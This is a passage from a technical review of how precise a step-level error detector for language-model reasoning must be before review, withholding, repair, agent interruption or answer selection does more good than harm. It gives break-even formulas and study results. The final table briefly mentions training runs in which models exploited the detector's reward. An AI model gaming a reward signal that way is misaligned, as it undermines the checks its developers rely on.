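A detector is accurate enough for a use if acting on its flags does more good than harm. That depends on how much acting on a correct flag helps and how much acting on a wrong one harms. For review, withholding and repair, the detector needs a minimum precision, which is easy to calculate from these two quantities. Measuring them is harder, and few studies have done it.

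### Sending flags to a reviewer

A check costs the same whether the flag is right or wrong, but it prevents a loss only when the flag is right. If a check costs *c* and catching an error prevents a loss of *L*, checking a flag is worthwhile on average when

precision > *c* / *L*.

If a check costs $5 and an error costs $500, the break-even threshold is 1%, which means reviewers break even when they check 99 false alarms for every real error. If they recognise only half of the real errors, the threshold doubles to 2%.

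When the threshold is this low, checking can be worthwhile even without a detector. In the earlier example of 10,000 traces, 2% were wrong, so checking a random trace would prevent an average loss of $10. The monitor in that example, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, still helps a great deal:

| Traces the reviewers check | Cost of checks | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
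| All 10,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| The 650 flagged ones | $3,250 | $80,000 | $76,750 |

A check prevents an average loss of $123 on a flagged trace but only about $2 on an unflagged one, which is less than the check costs. At these prices, missed errors matter much more than false alarms. Raising recall from 80% to 90% would save nearly $10,000 more, while halving the false alarms would save about $1,200. A review team can therefore use a low cutoff for flagging traces.

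Withholding flagged answers without a check needs higher precision, because each false alarm then costs the user a right answer. If losing a right answer costs *V* and withholding a wrong one prevents a loss of *L*, withholding is worthwhile when

precision > *V* / (*V* + *L*).

The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer and a missing right answer do equal harm. It is 25%, about the precision of the monitor above, if a wrong answer does three times as much harm. The same formula applies to halting a model partway through, except that halting also saves compute.

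### Break-even precision for repair

In a repair loop, suppose that acting on a flag at a real error raises the chance of a right answer by some *gain*, and acting on a flag at a sound step lowers it by some *damage*. The average change in accuracy per flag is

precision × gain − (1 − precision) × damage,

which is positive when

precision > damage / (gain + damage).

Theron uses "break-even precision" for the share of flags that must be right for the gains to equal the losses. In the experiment with substituted confidence ratings, using the standard prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gained 10.2 points after a wrong step and lost 13.0 after a sound one when a 10% rating replaced a 95% one. The break-even precision is therefore 13.0 / 23.2, or 56%. Each flag would add about 0.9 points on average if 60% of the flags were right, but would lose 1.4 if only 50% were.

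| Break-even precision | Standard prompt | Prompt that also tells the model to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 44.6% | 20.5% |

The thresholds range from 20.5% to 81.4%. Mistral has the highest because it gains only 2.5 points with the second prompt when the flag is right. Doubt lowers its score by 11.0 points with that prompt, compared with 22.8 for Llama. Because Mistral's gain is so small, its threshold is sensitive to errors in measuring it. If the true gain were 5 points, the threshold would fall to 69%.

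The lowest figure is the least reliable because Phi-4's results come from 25 flawed traces and 18 sound ones, and the damage with the second prompt was not statistically significant. Theron warns that 20.5% is a best case.

Using the model's own ratings as the baseline instead of 95% raises the standard-prompt threshold from 56% to 64% for Llama and from 67% to 81% for Mistral, assuming the damage stays the same. The damage might change, but Theron didn't test sound traces with the models' own ratings.

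#### When the flag is on the wrong step

Theron took the error locations from labels, so all eight thresholds are calculated as if every correct flag falls on the first error. A real detector will sometimes flag another step in a faulty trace. If only 60% of Llama's correct flags marked the right step and the other 40% repaired nothing, the average gain would drop from 10.2 points to 6.1, and the break-even precision would rise from 56% to 68%.

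A wrong hint about where an error is may be worse than no hint. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without a hint, but 15.5% when the prompt included the model's own guess at the error's location. For a Claude model, the rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8%.

A detector that checks every step can also raise a false alarm before it reaches the error. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, this happens 22.6% of the time when the error is at step 6. Theron counts this as a further 22.6-point loss, which seems too pessimistic because a false alarm spoils only some of the traces it interrupts. Even at Llama's highest damage of 22.8 points, the loss would be 22.6% of that, or about 5 points.

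#### The threshold for a full retry

Hegde derives the same formula for retries, with the repair rate as the gain and the damage rate as the damage. At a repair rate of 12.3% and a damage rate of 74.6%, the break-even precision is 85.9%. The detector's precision was 87.6%, 1.7 points above break-even, and the retries added eight right answers. But the damage rate comes from only 67 flagged answers that were originally right, and the repair rate is uncertain too. The true threshold could be anywhere from about 82% to 89%, so it isn't clear that the detector's precision was above it.

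Passing the threshold is also a low standard. According to Hegde, a perfect repair rate at the same precision would have added about 415 right answers to those eight.

Calculating these thresholds requires knowing which answers changed, but many studies report only accuracy before and after. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how little can be learned from those totals. In the test by Huang and colleagues, one round of revision reduced GPT-4's right answers from 191 out of 200 to 183. The revision may have fixed none of the nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17. The break-even precision would be 100% in the first case and 8% in the second.

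### Simulated detectors

Tyen and colleagues simulated detectors of known accuracy and ran their backtracking program with each. For 70% accuracy, for example, they supplied the true location of the first error for 70% of the traces. For the other 30%, they drew a wrong location at random, keeping the overall distribution of locations the same as in the dataset. "No error" counted as a location, so a simulated detector could miss an error or report one in a trace that had none.

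On most of the five tasks, backtracking repaired a larger share of wrong answers than it broke of right ones once localisation accuracy reached about 60% to 70%. The share of right answers broken also levelled off at around 65% accuracy. Backtracking can therefore work with an imperfect detector, but detectors at the time were mostly not accurate enough. GPT-4 reached 60% on two of the five tasks, and the small detector that Tyen and colleagues trained didn't reach 40% on any.

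The 60% to 70% range is not a minimum. Cutting traces at random locations, as a control, already produced larger gains than losses on three of the tasks (swapped objects, logical deduction and arithmetic). Comparing gains with losses also gives the two rates equal weight, which is right only for a model that starts with half of its answers correct. A model that starts at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so its repair rate would have to be more than nine times its damage rate for its accuracy to improve.

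Localisation accuracy, unlike break-even precision, gives credit for passing sound traces. If 2% of traces are wrong, a detector that never flags anything has a localisation accuracy of 98% but can't trigger any repairs. The monitor with 80% recall and 5% false alarms would have a localisation accuracy of about 95% if it always named the right step, but only 25% of its flags would be right. Its accuracy would be far above the 60% to 70% range, while its precision would still be below most of Theron's thresholds.

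### Why a better model needs a better detector

The share of answers that a model gets right at the start affects every repair method. If the starting accuracy is *a*, and *R* and *D* are the repair and damage rates over all wrong and all right answers, including those the detector doesn't flag, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × *R* − *a* × *D*.

For the swapped-objects task, *R* is 43.9% and *D* is 6.7%, which is why Tyen and colleagues expect repair to help a model that starts at 50% but harm one that starts at 99%. The two effects balance when *a* = *R* / (*R* + *D*), or about 87%. The same calculation for all five tasks gives the highest starting accuracy at which backtracking would help:

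| Task | Cut at the true error | Cut at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 68% | 43% |
| Swapped objects | 87% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 76% | 62% |
| Arithmetic | no limit found | 54% |
| Brackets | 73% | 24% |

More accurate error locations raise the limit on every task, but the figures are rough. Only three right answers became wrong on the swapped-objects task, so the true damage rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%, which would put the limit between 71% and 95%. The arithmetic task has no limit only because none of its 45 right answers became wrong.

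The calculation also assumes that the rates stay the same as the model improves. Reitich found that rates from a pooled sample can give poor predictions when the mix of easy and hard problems changes. Better models may also repair a smaller share of their errors, since the errors they still make are probably harder. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the strongest model was 94% accurate and corrected 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models corrected 27% and 29%. At the strongest model's rates, revision raises accuracy only if it breaks fewer than 1.1% of right answers. But a model that accurate makes few errors, so its repair rate is uncertain.

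#### The same operation with opposite effects

Reitich gives all the counts for an example in which Llama 3.2 and a Mistral model each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again with the other model's working in the prompt.

| | Llama with Mistral's working | Mistral with Llama's working |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers made right | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
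| Right answers made wrong | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Mistral's working did Llama more harm than good, even though Llama's repair rate (40%) was higher than its damage rate (27%), because Llama had five times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. Using no detector is equivalent to flagging every answer, so the precision was the share of answers that were wrong, 16%. The break-even precision was 41%. Sending Mistral's working only for answers flagged by a detector could have made the help worthwhile if more than 41% of the flags were right and the two rates stayed the same.

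#### One detector at three base rates

The precision of the monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate depends heavily on the base rate. The table compares this precision with Theron's eight thresholds. The last column gives the highest false-alarm rate that would still meet Llama's 56% threshold at the same recall.

| Share of traces that are wrong | Precision | Repair thresholds passed | False-alarm limit for Llama |
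|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 1 of 8 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 64% | 6 of 8 | 7.0% |
| 40% | 91% | 8 of 8 | 42% |

When 2% of traces are wrong, the monitor easily meets the 1% threshold for review, but the only repair threshold it meets is Phi-4's uncertain 20.5%. When 40% are wrong, it meets all eight repair thresholds and also Hegde's 85.9%. As the share of wrong traces falls from 40% to 2%, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for Llama falls by a factor of more than 30. If a developer improves a model but not its detector, a repair loop that used to help could therefore become harmful.

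#### Repeated repair

Repeating the loop doesn't remove the limit. If the rates stay constant, each round moves accuracy closer to *R* / (*R* + *D*), from above or below. With the rates for swapped objects, a model that starts at 50% would reach 69%, 78% and 82% in the first three rounds and never exceed 87%.

The limit disappears if the loop never breaks a right answer. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the accuracy after *t* rounds in that case as

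1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *R*)ᵗ.

The same model would then reach 72%, 84% and 91%, and eventually approach 100%. In practice, the repair rate would probably fall each round, because the first rounds fix the easiest errors. The formula still shows why preventing damage becomes more valuable the longer a loop runs.

#### An accurate critic that does harm

Experiments on running agents can test these calculations. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts after each action whether an agent's run will fail. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

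The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on steps from tasks outside its training data, but its interventions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0% to about 38% on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Two other agents lost between 0 and 7 percentage points on the same questions. The critic was less accurate on MiniMax's runs, with an AUROC of 0.90, but Vasudev and colleagues attribute MiniMax's larger drop mainly to how badly interruptions disrupted that agent. They put its ratio of disruption to recovery at 7.3 to 1. By the same formula, intervention would help only if MiniMax failed on more than 88% of tasks, and it failed on 36% without intervention.

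Intervention did help on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agents usually fail. In a 50-task pilot, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so it should raise the success rate only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time. Because the agent failed more often than that, Vasudev and colleagues predicted a gain. In the full 202-task test, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

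This threshold applies to the agent's failure rate rather than the critic's precision, because the rescue and disruption rates already include the critic's mistakes. A developer can therefore run such a pilot without labelling any steps. But one of the two rates usually comes from very few cases. Qwen succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run of the pilot, so the 56% is rough. If a model fails on 2% of tasks, a pilot of 50 would contain about one failure, and collecting 50 failures would take around 2,500 tasks.

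Some of the disruption might have happened without the critic, because an agent that succeeds once at a hard task may fail on a second attempt. Running the agent twice without intervention would show how much of the 56% is ordinary variation between runs.

### Flagging too early or too late

A detector can place the first error too early or too late, and a single accuracy figure does not show which. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) distinguish soundness mistakes, where the detector accepts a wrong step because it places the first error too late or misses it, from completeness mistakes, where it rejects a sound step because it places the error too early. They argue that soundness mistakes are often worse because the model then builds on the error, whereas after a sound step is rejected, it usually only has to try again.

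Their theory concerns a detector that learns as it works. It reads a trace, predicts where the first error is, and then gets the true location from an expert. The researchers cap its soundness mistakes and ask how few mistakes of both kinds it can make in total.

Allowing a detector even one soundness mistake, meaning one wrong trace accepted, can prevent a very large number of false alarms. As an extreme example, suppose there are 1,000 possible rules for what counts as an error, and each rule rejects exactly one trace, a different one for each rule. A detector that must never accept a wrong trace has to reject every suspect trace until the expert clears it, which could take 999 false alarms. A detector allowed one soundness mistake can accept every trace until that mistake reveals the bad one, and it makes no mistakes after that.

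An operator who knows the cost of each kind of mistake can instead minimise

(cost of a late flag × number of late flags) + (cost of an early flag × number of early flags).

Balcan and colleagues characterise the lowest total cost that a detector can guarantee for any such pair of costs.

#### Filtering steps as the model writes

The theory also applies to a system that writes one step at a time. The model proposes a next step, and the detector accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model proposes another step, and after too many rejections the system answers "I don't know". The guaranteed limit on wrong traces is determined by the errors the detector misses. False alarms raise only the limit on "I don't know" answers.

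An invented example shows how different the effects can be. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, so it completes a sound trace only 0.1% of the time. The system regenerates each step until the detector accepts it.

| Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Completed traces that are sound | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 0% | 16% | 1.7 |
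| 98% | 5% | 81% | 2.1 |
| 98% | 50% | 68% | 3.8 |

Catching 98% of the wrong steps instead of 80% raises the share of sound traces from 15% to 81%, whereas removing all the false alarms barely helps. A detector that rejects half of the sound steps still works well if it misses few wrong ones, though it requires about twice as many attempts.

False alarms did more damage in the break-even results because the repair methods were different. A filter replaces only the rejected step and keeps the steps already accepted. In Theron's experiment, the low rating stayed in the text and made the model less confident in sound work. Hegde's retries discarded the whole answer. A system that replaces one step without leaving a comment in the text should therefore tolerate more false alarms, although none of these studies compared the three methods on the same traces.

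False alarms can do harm in the theory too. If the model's next proposal depends on earlier rejections, wrongly rejecting a sound step can push the model towards errors the detector has never encountered. Balcan and colleagues prove that training on examples from a perfect verifier can leave a detector vulnerable to this, because a perfect verifier never raises the false alarms that lead to such errors. They recommend training the detector on the traces that result from its own decisions.

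The guarantees hold only if at least one rule available to the detector is perfect and a correct next step always has some minimum chance of appearing. A model that consistently misreads a question would fail the second condition. The paper offers a way to think about the two kinds of mistake, but it contains no experiments with language models and so gives no target accuracy.

### Choosing among finished answers

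Choosing among complete answers has a much lower threshold than repair. Suppose a model answers a question twice, independently, and is right with probability *p* each time. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the detector prefers the right one with probability *q*. The chosen answer is right with probability

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*,

which is higher than *p* whenever *q* is above 50%. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 70%, accuracy rises to 69.6%. If *p* is 98%, it rises to 98.8%.

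The threshold doesn't depend on the model's starting accuracy. A false alarm on a right answer does harm only if the alternative answer is wrong, and a better model produces fewer wrong alternatives. Using flags to choose between answers is therefore safer for strong models, and Vasudev and colleagues recommend it over intervention for agents that are easily disrupted by interruptions.

Being better than chance isn't enough to justify generating extra answers, though. With more than two attempts, the detector should also beat a majority vote over the same number of attempts. *q* has to be measured by comparing answers to the same question, because a detector that mainly recognises hard questions could have a high AUROC across a dataset and still be unable to tell which of two answers to one question is better.

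### Thresholds by use

The figures below come from different models, tasks and definitions, so they are examples of what each use can require and not general standards.

| Use | Measure that matters most | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating error rates | How precisely the operator knows the false-alarm rate | No minimum precision, but recall must exceed the false-alarm rate | Algebra; no measured threshold |
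| Human review | Precision, then recall | Cost of a check / loss prevented; 1% for a $5 check and a $500 error | Algebra with invented prices; no measured threshold |
| Withholding or halting | Precision on whole traces | Cost of losing a right answer / (that cost + loss prevented); 50% if the costs are equal | Algebra; no measured threshold |
| Choosing among answers | How often the detector prefers the right answer to the same question | Above 50%, and better than a majority vote to justify the cost | Algebra; no measured threshold |
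| Repair by lowering confidence | Precision at the exact step | 20.5% to 81.4% | Theron: four small models, true error locations |
| Repair by a full retry | Precision on whole traces | 85.9% | Hegde: one weak model |
| Repair by backtracking | Localisation accuracy and starting accuracy | Gains exceed losses by about 60% to 70% localisation accuracy on most tasks | Tyen and colleagues: simulated detectors |
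| Interrupting an agent | The agent's failure rate | 82% for one agent on household tasks | Vasudev and colleagues: pilot of 50 tasks |
| Filtering steps during writing | Share of wrong steps accepted | Depends on the tolerable share of wrong traces | Balcan and colleagues: theory; no measured threshold |
| Training | Whether the model can exploit the detector's mistakes | Unknown | Training runs that collapsed or exploited the reward; no measured threshold |
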